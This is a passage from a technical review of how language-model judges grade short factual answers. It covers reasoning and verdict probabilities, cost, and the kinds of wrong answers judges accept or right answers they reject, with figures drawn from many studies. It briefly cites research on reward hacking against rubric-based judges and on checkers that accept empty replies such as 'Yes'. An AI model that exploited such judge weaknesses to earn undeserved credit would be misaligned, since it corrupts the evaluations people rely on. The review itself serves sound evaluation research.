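A judge can be consistent without being accurate, since one that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent. Across the 13 judges, however, inconsistency had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on questions with known preferences. These percentages are weak evidence of how often a judge would be wrong when it gives a yes or no to a single short answer, because there is no second response to swap.

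### What reasoning does to the probability of "yes"

A judge's output also contains more information than one word. Before it writes the verdict, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) turns these into a single number:

p(yes) = Q(yes) / (Q(yes) + Q(no))

Q(yes) is the total probability of the tokens that express a yes, such as "Yes" and "yes", and Q(no) is the corresponding total for a no. A Q(yes) of 0.55 marks a borderline case that a person might check, while 0.99 does not, but a program that keeps only the word records both as "yes".

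Writing out reasoning first tends to remove borderline values by concentrating the judge's probabilities on a narrower range of scores. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score responses from 1 to 9, with and without a brief explanation first, and measured the spread of the probabilities over those scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's standard deviation on RewardBench fell from 0.103 without an explanation to 0.039 with one, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.101 to 0.060.

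The effect on accuracy depended on how the researchers read the scores. When they averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability, explanations lowered accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. For example, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.3% to 72.7% on RewardBench. When they took only the most probable score, which is closer to how a program reads a yes or no, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate with an explanation (85.1%) than without one (84.0%). Explanations also usually helped when the judge picked the better of two responses directly. These tests all concerned the quality of general responses, which leaves more room for shades of opinion than whether two short answers match.

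The reason for the narrowing is that the judge has often settled the matter by the time it reaches the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tried to read a judge's doubts from the probabilities at the verdict field of a JSON object in which a reasoning field came first. It concluded that the verdict token only copies a decision already present in the text. With x as the prompt and r as the reasoning, the overall chance of a yes is

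p(yes | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(yes | x, r)

where the sum runs over every explanation the judge might write. A single run shows only one term. If 70% of the possible explanations lead to a yes, a single run might show a probability of 0.99 or of 0.01, and neither reveals the split. Running the judge many times and counting the votes does.

The same arithmetic shows when voting helps. If each verdict has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong only 10.4% of the time. But if the judge misjudges a particular answer in 70% of runs, a majority of three is wrong 78% of the time. Different models can also make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three judges reached 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

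Probabilities are easier to use with a verdict-only prompt, provided that the judge starts with its verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges started with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs, compared with under 3% for Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. On such pairs, a program that reads the verdict from the first token's probabilities mostly gets whichever response was shown first. Across 924 of them, the verdict read this way changed 89.7% of the time when the two responses swapped places, compared with 47.5% when the judge was allowed to finish writing. Accuracy moved by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so a tester who checked only accuracy could miss the problem.

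### Does the explanation account for the verdict?

An explanation written after the verdict cannot have influenced the verdict, and may contradict it. Villuri and colleagues found that some judges gave one choice first and then reached the other in their explanation, on up to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the judge. A program that reads only the first token records the initial choice instead of the final one. These cases show that writing an explanation can sometimes change a judge's decision, which is a modest argument for putting the explanation first.

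A verdict can contradict the explanation that precedes it. Kamalloo and colleagues attributed such contradictions to bad luck in generating a particular output, which was one of their reasons for voting. Even when the two agree, the judge may have been likely to answer "no" from the start and then written a justification.

A tester could check whether the explanation affects the verdict by editing the explanation and letting the judge continue from there. Suppose the judge has written that the final answer is 1937, and the tester changes this to 1933. If the verdict stays the same, that sentence probably did not decide it. Most checks measure whether the explanation and verdict agree, which cannot show whether one affected the other.

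People who audit a judge can therefore rely on some parts of its explanation more than others. They can compare a quoted final answer with the reply, and a quoted reference answer with the test's records. A statement such as "the added day and month did not affect my decision" is much harder to verify.

### What reasoning costs

Developers pay for the tokens that a judge reads and for those it writes, and the ones it writes usually cost more. For N answers, the cost is N × (αI + βO), where I and O are the numbers of input and output tokens per answer and α and β are their prices. Suppose that a prompt has 300 tokens and that output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens:

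| Method | Output tokens per answer | Cost relative to a one-word verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One-word verdict, with formatting | 10 | 1 |
| Short explanation | 150 | 3 |
| Three short explanations and a vote | 450 | 9 |
| Long thinking | 2,000 | 29 |

*SLMJury* reports a nearly 800-fold saving from one-word verdicts, but that figure compares a 10-token output limit for one-word verdicts with an 8,192-token limit for reasoning, and leaves out the cost of reading the prompt. At the prices assumed here, even a judge that used all 8,192 tokens would cost about 118 times as much as a one-word verdict, and most judges stop well before the limit.

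Zhang and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3 judge used roughly 19 times as many tokens when thinking as when it wrote only a short explanation, and the two larger ones used about six times as many. They also asked the judge whether it needed to think about each pair. It answered yes more than 99% of the time, so asking saved almost no tokens.

A small separate program, trained on pairs with known preferences, was better at choosing which pairs to send to the thinking judge. With one pair of 8-billion-parameter models, the judge without thinking was right 67.3% of the time, and the thinking judge was right 79.9% of the time at 4.1 times the cost. Sending only the pairs the program selected to the thinking judge gave 80.4% accuracy at about 2.5 times the cost. Nobody has shown that the same program would work for short factual answers, where there is less to gain.

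Voting can also take fewer calls. *CLEV* (2025), a method for grading free-form answers, runs two judges and calls a third only if they disagree. For yes-or-no verdicts, this always gives the same result as a vote of all three, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. If the first two agree on 90% of answers, the method averages 2.1 calls per answer instead of 3.

For a test of names, dates and places with reliable reference answers, a verdict-only prompt or a short explanation is a sensible starting point. Longer reasoning is easier to justify if the judge is a small model, the replies are long, or the comparison involves converting units or simplifying a formula. A short explanation is also worth generating if people will read it to find faults in the test.

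Testers can also combine the methods by asking for a one-word verdict on every answer and using long thinking only where p(yes) is close to 0.5. If that were 5% of answers, the total cost in the example above would be about 2.5 times that of one-word verdicts alone, compared with 29 times for long thinking on every answer. This would not catch the judge's confident mistakes.

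## Which wrong answers does a judge accept?

A judge that has a reference answer rarely accepts the wrong person, place or date. It is more likely to accept an incomplete or vague answer, partly because tests differ on whether such answers count as wrong. Without a reference answer, judges accept many more wrong answers, especially ones that come with fluent reasoning.

### Trivia answers sorted by type of mistake

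Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown in *Judging the Judges* (2024). They chose trivia questions because people seldom disagree about the answers, so most disagreements between a person and a judge would be errors by the judge. They randomly sampled 400 TriviaQA questions and collected answers from nine models: GPT-4 Turbo, plus base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and of three sizes of Llama 2. People labeled all 3,600 answers.

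Eleven language models then judged the same answers. The prompt was verdict-only: each judge saw the question, the reference answers and the candidate answer, and had to reply with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". The judges are old models, from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agreed most closely with people.

To find out which mistakes got past the best judges, the researchers sorted 900 answers from the smallest Llama 2 model by type of error. Their example is a question about the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey, with the reference answer "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I". The table shows how often each judge correctly rejected each type of wrong answer:

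| Type of mistake | Example | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | James I in place of Henry VIII | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Under-specified | "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", without numbers | 33.9% | 23.3% |
| Too few entities | Only four monarchs | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Too many entities | All five, plus James I | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Other | "I do not know" | 20.0% | 40.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo accepted fewer than 2% of the answers that named a wrong entity, but about two thirds of the under-specified answers. Llama 3 70B accepted about three quarters of the under-specified answers. The last three types were rare, so their percentages are based on few answers.

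### Why incomplete answers get through

An incomplete answer, unlike a wrong name, may not conflict with the reference answer. Every word of "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" agrees with the reference, so to reject it, the judge has to detect what is missing and count it as an error. Many people would accept this answer, since Edward VI was the only Tudor king named Edward.

The judges also had looser instructions than the human raters. The raters' guidelines said to mark "December" incorrect if the reference answer is "December 20". The judges' main prompt had no such rule and asked only whether the response was correct, based on the references. Some of the wrong answers the judges accepted therefore reflect this difference. It may not explain all of them, because adding detailed guidelines to the prompt only slightly raised the best judges' overall agreement with people.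 However, Thakur and colleagues did not report the effect on under-specified answers separately.

Later tests use different rules for partial answers. The judge prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) includes an example that marks "Malia" incorrect because the reference answer is "Malia and Sasha". The rules in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) count subset answers and "correct vagueness" as correct, so "Malia" could pass. It would also pass under the multi-answer prompt in *Why Don't You Know?*. Accepting "Malia" is therefore a judging error only if the rules require both names.

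Some newer judges are stricter than people about incomplete answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about legislation, the judge sometimes rejected answers that were consistent with the facts but under-specified, and human raters accepted them. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language test of how well models remember facts about a user, has its judges distinguish incomplete answers from wrong ones. Its researchers sorted the errors of two judges by hand:

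| Judge's error | POLLUX (77 errors) | DeepSeek-R1 (96 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Called an incomplete answer correct | 0 | 3 |
| Called a correct answer incomplete | 19 | 9 |

A separate label for incomplete answers probably helps, because the judge no longer has to label them "correct" or "incorrect". The comparison with the 2024 results is loose, though, because the judges and questions differ. A third of DeepSeek-R1's errors were more serious. It called 21 wrong answers correct and another 11 over-informative, meaning right but with more detail than necessary.

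*ListQA* avoids the problem for lists by having the judge give a verdict on each item. People checked 3,313 of these verdicts on answers from three models. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gave each model a slightly lower score than people did, so it was not accepting extra items overall.

A judge can also accept a wrong answer that contains the right name. In *LazyMem* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, annotators found that the judge sometimes missed a mistake because of shared keywords, for example when an answer named the correct entity but gave the wrong length of time. If the reference answer is "Kyoto, for three weeks", then "Kyoto, for three months" is wrong even though most of the words match. A prompt can reduce this risk by asking the judge to check the place and the length of stay separately.

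### Answers that have nothing to do with the question

Thakur and colleagues also gave the judges fake answers, all of them wrong. Some were just "Yes", some were "Sure", and some repeated the question. The judges generally rejected the repeated questions, but several accepted "Yes" and "Sure" surprisingly often. Llama 2 70B accepted a significant number of fake answers even though it agreed fairly well with people on real ones.

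This is odd because another author's name is a more plausible answer than "Yes". Thakur and colleagues suggest that a plausible wrong name gives the judge something to compare with the reference answer. When the candidate answer is unrelated to the question, the judge may mistakenly evaluate one of the reference answers instead, and so return a verdict of "correct". Thakur and colleagues did not test this explanation and say the cause needs more research.

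Other judges have this problem too. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of the automatic checkers that score answers during model training, and they report in *Checking the Checkers* that some judges accept replies with no content. Testers can easily repeat the "Yes" and "Sure" check on a new judge because they know in advance that nearly every such reply is wrong, so they don't need human labels.

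### Two error rates from a model of leniency

Thakur and colleagues model a judge's bias with two probabilities. The judge evaluates an answer properly with probability Pc. Otherwise, it outputs "correct" with probability P+, whether or not the answer is right. A P+ above 0.5 means that the judge is more likely to output "correct" than "incorrect" when it is not evaluating properly.

To accept a wrong answer, the judge must fail to evaluate it properly and then say "correct". To reject a right answer, it must fail to evaluate it properly and then say "incorrect". This gives

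- false acceptance rate = (1 − Pc) × P+
- false rejection rate = (1 − Pc) × (1 − P+)

For GPT-4 Turbo, Pc is 0.87 and P+ is 0.69. Its false acceptance rate is therefore 0.13 × 0.69, or about 9%, and its false rejection rate is 0.13 × 0.31, or about 4%. The same calculation for six of the judges gives:

| Judge | Pc | P+ | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9.0% | 4.0% |
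| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 9.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 11.7% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 18.9% | 4.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.87 | 22.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 33.7% | 0.3% |

These judges differ mainly in how many wrong answers they accept. All six reject fewer than 5% of right answers, but the share of wrong answers they accept ranges from 9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 34% for Llama 2 70B.

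The model does not show that judges guess at random. The two formulas can be turned around:

- Pc = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate
- P+ = false acceptance rate / (false acceptance rate + false rejection rate)

So Pc and P+ are another way of writing the two error rates. Suppose a judge always accepts under-specified answers and makes no other mistakes. Its false rejection rate is zero, so its P+ is 1. In the model, this means the judge sometimes says "correct" without checking the answer, when in fact it is consistently applying a lenient rule.

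Thakur and colleagues also report that the judges that agree best with people tend to make more false rejections than false acceptances. This compares numbers of errors, while the table gives error rates. The two can differ because people accepted about 70% of the answers, which left more right answers to reject than wrong ones to accept. Out of 100 answers, GPT-4 Turbo would wrongly reject 4.0% of the 70 right ones, or 2.8 answers, and wrongly accept 9.0% of the 30 wrong ones, or 2.7 answers. The two counts are almost equal, although a wrong answer is more than twice as likely as a right one to be misjudged.

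In this model, a judge makes more false rejections than false acceptances whenever the share of right answers is larger than its P+. That share is 0.70, so the condition barely holds for GPT-4 Turbo, whose P+ is 0.69, and fails for Llama 3 70B, whose P+ is 0.90. Out of 100 answers, Llama 3 70B would make about 3.5 false acceptances and 0.9 false rejections. The study's scores support this, because Llama 3 70B gave all nine models higher scores than people did, which is possible only if it made more false acceptances than false rejections. The statement about well-aligned judges therefore fits GPT-4 Turbo but not Llama 3 70B.

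### Error rates in newer studies

Several newer judges that are given a reference answer accept few wrong answers. While Feng and colleagues were developing their method, a judge giving yes-or-no verdicts on 624 answers wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66. On their fresh sample from EVOUNA, BEM and PEDANTS, older programs trained to recognize equivalent answers, accepted far more wrong answers than the model judge did. They gave wrong answers average scores of 0.40 and 0.32, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1.

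The judge in *Beyond Case Law* accepted wrong answers in 0.9% of all cases. People marked 28.0% of the answers wrong, so the judge accepted 3.2% of the wrong answers. It rejected 15.0% of the correct ones. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5-mini accepted 0.46% of the answers that people had labeled wrong in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. That figure excludes 147 of 2,000 responses, which the judge called wrong on its first pass and factual on its second.

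*KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared a GPT-5 judge with a fixed rule on exam questions whose answers are whole numbers. The judge accepted an answer that the rule rejected in 0.50% of the 70,431 replies, and rejected an answer that the rule accepted in 0.19%. Both percentages are shares of all the replies, not of the wrong or right ones, and some of the disagreements could be due to errors in the rule.

A judge can wrongly reject far more answers than it wrongly accepts on one test, but make both errors about equally often on another. In *LazyMem*, people reviewed the judge's verdicts on two tests of long-term memory. On LongMemEval, they found 18 false rejections and 16 false acceptances among 1,300 verdicts. On LoCoMo, they found 293 false rejections and one false acceptance among 3,768. A tester who checked the judge only on LongMemEval would have expected its errors to nearly cancel out on LoCoMo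 too.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that model judges lean toward accepting, but much of their evidence comes from mathematics. They cite these studies:

- Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested a model judge on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers.
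- El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Corrected GRPO*, tested AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics solutions, on examples that included deliberately corrupted answers.
- Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a weak judge check responses against lists of criteria in medicine and science. They compared its verdicts with those of a panel of leading models, not with human labels.

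The table sets these figures beside two studies of factual answers:

| Study | Material | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Trivia and search questions | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | Questions about legislation | 3.2% | 15.0% |
| Cai and colleagues | Mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |
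| Mahmoud and colleagues | Medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% |

The 33.6% for mathematics is not a reliable estimate for names and dates, since the rates range from 2.0% to 33.6% even within mathematics. Gupta and Joshi argue that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a program or a language model.

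Judges are also less accurate on hard cases. Gupta and Joshi cite *VerifyBench* (Yan and colleagues, 2026), in which general-purpose models lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on hard cases and the best systems lost about 8. They also cite *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which a judge without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. The stronger model's mistakes may be harder to notice.

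### When the judge also sees the reasoning

Many tested models explain how they reached an answer, and a judge that reads the whole reply also sees the explanation. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) measured how the explanation affects the verdict in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. The judge saw no reference answer, only the question and either the model's answer alone or the answer with the reasoning that led to it. It had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without writing any reasoning of its own.

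The researchers used 500 questions from each of four sets, two factual and two mathematical. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer, so the error rates below do not rest on human labels. The researchers counted "certain" as a yes and "uncertain" as a no, so a verdict of "uncertain" on a right answer counts as a false rejection.

The table covers Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, of which 384 were wrong and 116 were right. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all 500 answers. Dividing by the share of wrong or right answers gives these rates:

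| Judge | False acceptance, answer only | False acceptance, with reasoning | False rejection, answer only | False rejection, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 92% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

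The three weaker judges accepted more wrong answers after seeing the reasoning. In one example, a model had to name the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". Its reasoning put the song on the wrong album and then proceeded consistently to a wrong name. A judge that doesn't know the answer can check whether such reasoning is consistent, but not whether it is true.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 used the reasoning to find mistakes, and their false acceptance rates fell sharply. But they also rejected more right answers. Claude rejected 44% of them when given the reasoning, up from 9% without it. GPT-4o changed little. A right answer can follow from flawed reasoning, so a judge may be wrong to reject an answer because its reasoning is flawed.

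The stronger judges lost their advantage when a stronger model wrote the reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied the answers and reasoning for the same questions, GPT-4o's false acceptance rate rose from 17% to 87%, and Claude's rose from 12% to 63%. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate rose from 18% to 94% when it judged its own answers. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organized even when its answer is wrong.

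Overall agreement can hide this effect. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 94% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. As a judge of those answers, it accepted 12 of the 30 wrong ones without the reasoning and 26 with it, but its share of correct verdicts rose from 75.2% to 94.6% because it almost stopped rejecting right answers.

Tu and colleagues then tested what the judges were responding to by inserting four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as the number of days the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. They left the candidate answers unchanged. On a set of answers of which 44.8% were right, the share that GPT-4o accepted fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the beginning, and to 39.2% when they came at the end. DeepSeek-V3.1's share fell from 24.4% to 1.0% with the statements at the beginning, so it was rejecting nearly every right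 answer. Replacing the true statements with false ones usually lowered acceptance further, but more false statements did not always have a larger effect.

Reasoning should persuade a judge less when the judge has a reference answer to compare with the final answer. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), giving judges the solution resolved 85% of the cases where they had given physics answers too much credit, though they also gave too little credit more often. Tu and colleagues did not test judges with reference answers, so their results don't show how much fluent reasoning would sway a judge under the BrowseComp prompt. Testers can remove the risk by extracting the final answer in a separate step and showing it to the judge without the reasoning.

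## Which right answers does a judge reject?

OpenAI checked SimpleQA in 2024 by having a third person answer 1,000 of its questions, after two others had already agreed on each reference answer. The judge, a ChatGPT model with a grading prompt, rejected 56 of the third person's answers. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and looked for the cause:

| Cause of the rejection | Answers |
|---|---|
| The answer was right and the judge made a mistake | 15 |
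| The question or the reference answer was faulty | 28 |
| The answer was incomplete, such as a year without the month | 7 |
| The answer contradicted the source that the person cited | 6 |

Only the last two rows, 13 answers, are clearly the third person's mistakes.

If all 944 accepted answers were right, there were 959 right answers, and the judge rejected 15 of them, or 1.6%. Those 15 make up 27% of all the answers it rejected, because the person got so few questions wrong. At the same rate, a model that answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly would have about six right answers rejected, or 1% of its roughly 600 rejections.

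Wei and colleagues did not re-read the accepted answers. This hardly affects the false rejection rate, which would still be 1.6% if 20 of them were wrong. But the judge would then have accepted about a third of all the wrong answers, so the check is a poor measure of false acceptances.

The rate may also be lower than it would be for a model's answers. People tend to answer such questions briefly, while many models add background. OpenAI had already dropped every question for which a ChatGPT classifier could not match the first two people's answers to each other, which probably removed many answers that are hard to compare.

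### Grading the same reply ten times

Google researchers revised this judge's prompt in September 2025 for *SimpleQA Verified*. To find its weak points, they collected replies from several models and had the judge grade each one ten times at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. They then read the replies on which the ten grades disagreed most. Four patterns kept coming up:

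| Pattern | Question | Reference answer | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra information, or a correction to the question | Who governed Assam from February to May 1949? | Sri Prakasa | Sri Prakasa, who served until May 1950 |
| An approximate number | How many stars could Annie Jump Cannon classify per hour by 1913? | 200 | Three per minute, or 180 per hour |
| A claim that the information does not exist or is hard to find | What is the full name of the Colombian soccer player Juan Guzmán, born in 1988? | Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo | No player of that name in the major databases |
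| A soft refusal | How many years did Burt work in his department in the series *Severance*? | 7 | A very long time, but the series gives no exact number |

The grades differed on whether the reply was correct in the first two patterns, and on whether it was an attempt at all in the other two. Only the reply about Assam is clearly right, so it is the only one that a grade of "incorrect" would falsely reject. Grading a refusal "incorrect" also matters, because it counts an error against a model that made no claim.

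This method finds only replies on which the judge's repeated verdicts differ, so it misses right answers that the judge rejects ten times out of ten. Some of the disagreement may also disappear at the lower temperatures that testers normally use.

The revised prompt tells the judge to grade only the direct answer and to ignore extra information and corrections to the question unless they contradict the reference answer. In the Assam example, the reference contains no dates, so the judge can accept "Sri Prakasa" without deciding when he left office. However, a reply that includes a false date can now pass.

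*ContextBudget* (2026), a study of search agents, uses a different rule. Its judge may accept an answer with more detail than the reference only if the added detail is correct. The reference doesn't include that detail, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge to check it. A judge that wrongly dates Sri Prakasa's departure from office to 1949 would therefore reject a right answer to the question.

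### How close does a number have to be?

The original SimpleQA prompt required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. The leeway therefore depended on how the reference was written. A reference of "120k" has two significant figures, so anything from about 115,000 to 125,000 passes, a margin of 4% either way. If the reference is 8,282, only 8,282 passes. One example in the prompt contradicted the rule by counting 1.75 as correct for a height of 1.73 m.

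*SimpleQA Verified* drops the rule and writes an acceptable range into each numeric reference answer:

| Kind of number | Margin | Share of numeric questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of up to 50, and quantities that are exact by nature | None | 44% |
| Most quantities from 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 42% |
| Quantities above 10,000 | About 5% | 6% |
| Codes, identifiers and faulty data | Excluded from the scheme | 8% |

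One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The original reference answer was 8,282, and the old judge marked a model's reply of 8,333, which is 0.6% too high, as incorrect. The new reference answer is "8282 (acceptable range: anything between 8199 and 8365)", and the new judge marked the same reply correct.

A range doesn't settle whether an approximate answer deserves credit. Another question asks how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference is 2,111,578, and the old judge rejected a reply that was 46 visitors short. The new range runs from about 2.01 million to 2.22 million, so a guess of 2.2 million would also pass, even though the question asks for the exact number. But a 1% margin around 200 stars per hour runs only from 198 to 202, so the reply of 180 would still fail.

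The ranges help mainly because the judge no longer has to decide how close an answer must be to count as correct. The BrowseComp prompt leaves that open by allowing an undefined "small margin of error". On the same 1,073 questions, adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 56.5 to 58.4. F1 combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini attempted nearly every question, so the increase amounts to about 20 more answers marked correct. The researchers do not report how often the new judge agrees with people, so we can't tell how many of the additional answers a person would also accept.

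### Strict and loose wording

The BrowseComp prompt tells the judge to answer "no" if it finds any inconsistency or ambiguity. Later work on the same questions uses looser wording. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 of the BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so that testers can compare search agents on equal terms. Liu, Sun and Tan (2026), in *DAGent*, print the judge prompt they use for this test and say it follows the test's own grader. Under that prompt, the judge answers "no" only if the extracted answer is factually incorrect, lacks essential identifying information or contradicts the reference.

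The prompt also lists differences that the judge should overlook. They include name order, middle names and initials, honorifics, missing parts of a date, subtitles, accents, and additions such as "Inc." or "FC". Many of these are differences that a strict judge could take for an inconsistency. But some of them occasionally separate two answers:

| Reference answer | Candidate answer | "No" for any inconsistency or ambiguity | "No" only for an error, a missing essential or a contradiction |
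|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenal FC | Arsenal | Might reject a right answer | Accepts |
| George H. W. Bush | George Bush | Rejects, since the name fits two presidents | Might accept, since initials are on the list |
| *Mission: Impossible – Fallout* | *Mission: Impossible* | Rejects, since this is another film | Might accept, since subtitles are on the list |

Strict wording therefore risks false rejections, and loose wording risks false acceptances. Under the looser prompt, the judge should overlook a missing initial but reject an answer that lacks essential identifying information. These instructions conflict in the last two rows, where the initial is essential, and the judge has to detect the conflict itself.

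For BrowseComp's questions, the loose wording is probably safer, because finding the answer takes a long search and an agent that returns "Arsenal" has almost certainly found the right club. The strict wording makes more sense for a test about royal families or film series, where many answers differ only by a number or a subtitle. Strictness can also backfire, as it did for the small judges in *SLMJury* that reasoned before their verdicts.

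Studies that use BrowseComp-Plus don't all use the same judge. Chen and colleagues use GPT-4.1, Liu and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 for borderline cases, and *ContextBudget* uses Qwen3-32B with its own prompt wording. A difference of a point or two between scores from these studies could come from the judges instead of the agents.

### Right answers with a hedge

Judges also reject right answers for sounding unsure. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this on 2,000 answers from EVOUNA, half by GPT-4 and half by Bing Chat. The researchers used GPT-4o to write two more versions of each answer with the same facts, one with a confident phrase such as "I am certain" and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure", and checked the results by hand. Five judges then saw the question, the reference answer and one version, and replied only "yes" or "no".

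The table shows how often each judge rejected GPT-4's 844 right answers:

| Judge | Plain | With a confident phrase | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0% | 9.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o | 7.3% | 8.8% | 26.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.4% | 22.1% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.2% | 5.6% | 8.2% |

(The study's main table seems to have GPT-4 Turbo's results for right and wrong answers the wrong way round. The figures here combine its separate results for Natural Questions and TriviaQA.)

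A hedge more than tripled GPT-4o's false rejection rate and raised Llama 3 8B's tenfold. The effect was smaller on Bing Chat's answers, where GPT-4o's rate rose from 11.1% to 17.7%. GPT-4o also rejected more of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were hedged, so its false acceptance rate fell from 17.9% to 11.4%. The judge had become more likely to reject any hedged answer, right or wrong, rather than better at finding mistakes.

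Hedging barely changed how often people agreed with the recorded labels. Nine annotators, in three groups, each judged 100 answers in one of the versions. Agreement was 87.3% for plain and confident answers and 87.0% for hedged ones.

Some of the hedges could reasonably count against an answer. One of the 20 phrases is "I don't know", and another is "seems unlikely", which usually means that the speaker doubts the claim. These two phrases make up about 11% of the hedges, so they could explain part of GPT-4o's increase of 19 percentage points, but not all of it.

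Asking for reasoning first did not solve the problem. The researchers tried two changes to the prompt with Llama 3 70B, again on GPT-4's answers:

| Prompt | Plain right answers rejected | Hedged right answers rejected | Hedged wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | 5.2% | 8.2% | 23.8% |
| Verdict-only, with a warning that such phrases may be deceptive | 6.4% | 10.7% | 16.0% |
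| Reasoning, then verdict | 6.4% | 20.0% | 17.3% |

The table shows that reasoning made the judge less accurate on single factual answers that were hedged. Out of 1,000 such answers, its total errors rose from about 106 to about 196. It accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more than twice as many right ones. One possible reason is that writing an explanation gives the judge room to discuss the hedge and treat it as a flaw. The study concludes that both changes make judges more robust, but for reasoning this holds only in its other experiment, in which the judge picked the better of two responses.

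All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for current models. The problem is still worth checking for, because a judge like GPT-4o would give a lower score to a model that hedges its correct answers ("I'm not sure, but I think it was 1937") than to one that gives the same answers without hedging.

Extracting the final answer in a separate step avoids most of this, because the judge then receives the answer without the hedge. The revised prompt in *SimpleQA Verified* instead has the judge handle replies that mention several candidates by grading the one the reply settles on, or marking the reply "not attempted" if it settles on none. Under the old prompt, the judge might reject "It could be 1933 or 1937, but I think 1937" even if 1937 was correct, because hedging was acceptable only if the reply contained no incorrect information.

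### Faulty questions and reference answers

The 28 faulty items in SimpleQA's check are a different problem, because there the judge may have done exactly what its prompt asked. They are the basis of the estimate by Wei and colleagues that about 3% of the test's questions are faulty. The most common faults were:

- Ambiguous questions, such as one that asks for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying.
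- Reputable sources that disagree. History.com and Wikipedia, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.
- More than one right answer. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

If the reference answer to the Rolls-Royce question gives only 2014, but 2015 is also right, a judge that rejects 2015 has still compared the two years correctly. Rewording the judge's prompt would not help. The fix is to add 2015 to the reference answer or drop the question.

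Facts can also go out of date, as when Columbus overtook Cleveland as Ohio's largest city. SimpleQA is meant to avoid this problem by including only questions whose answers should not change. A question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy*, for instance, has to name the season.

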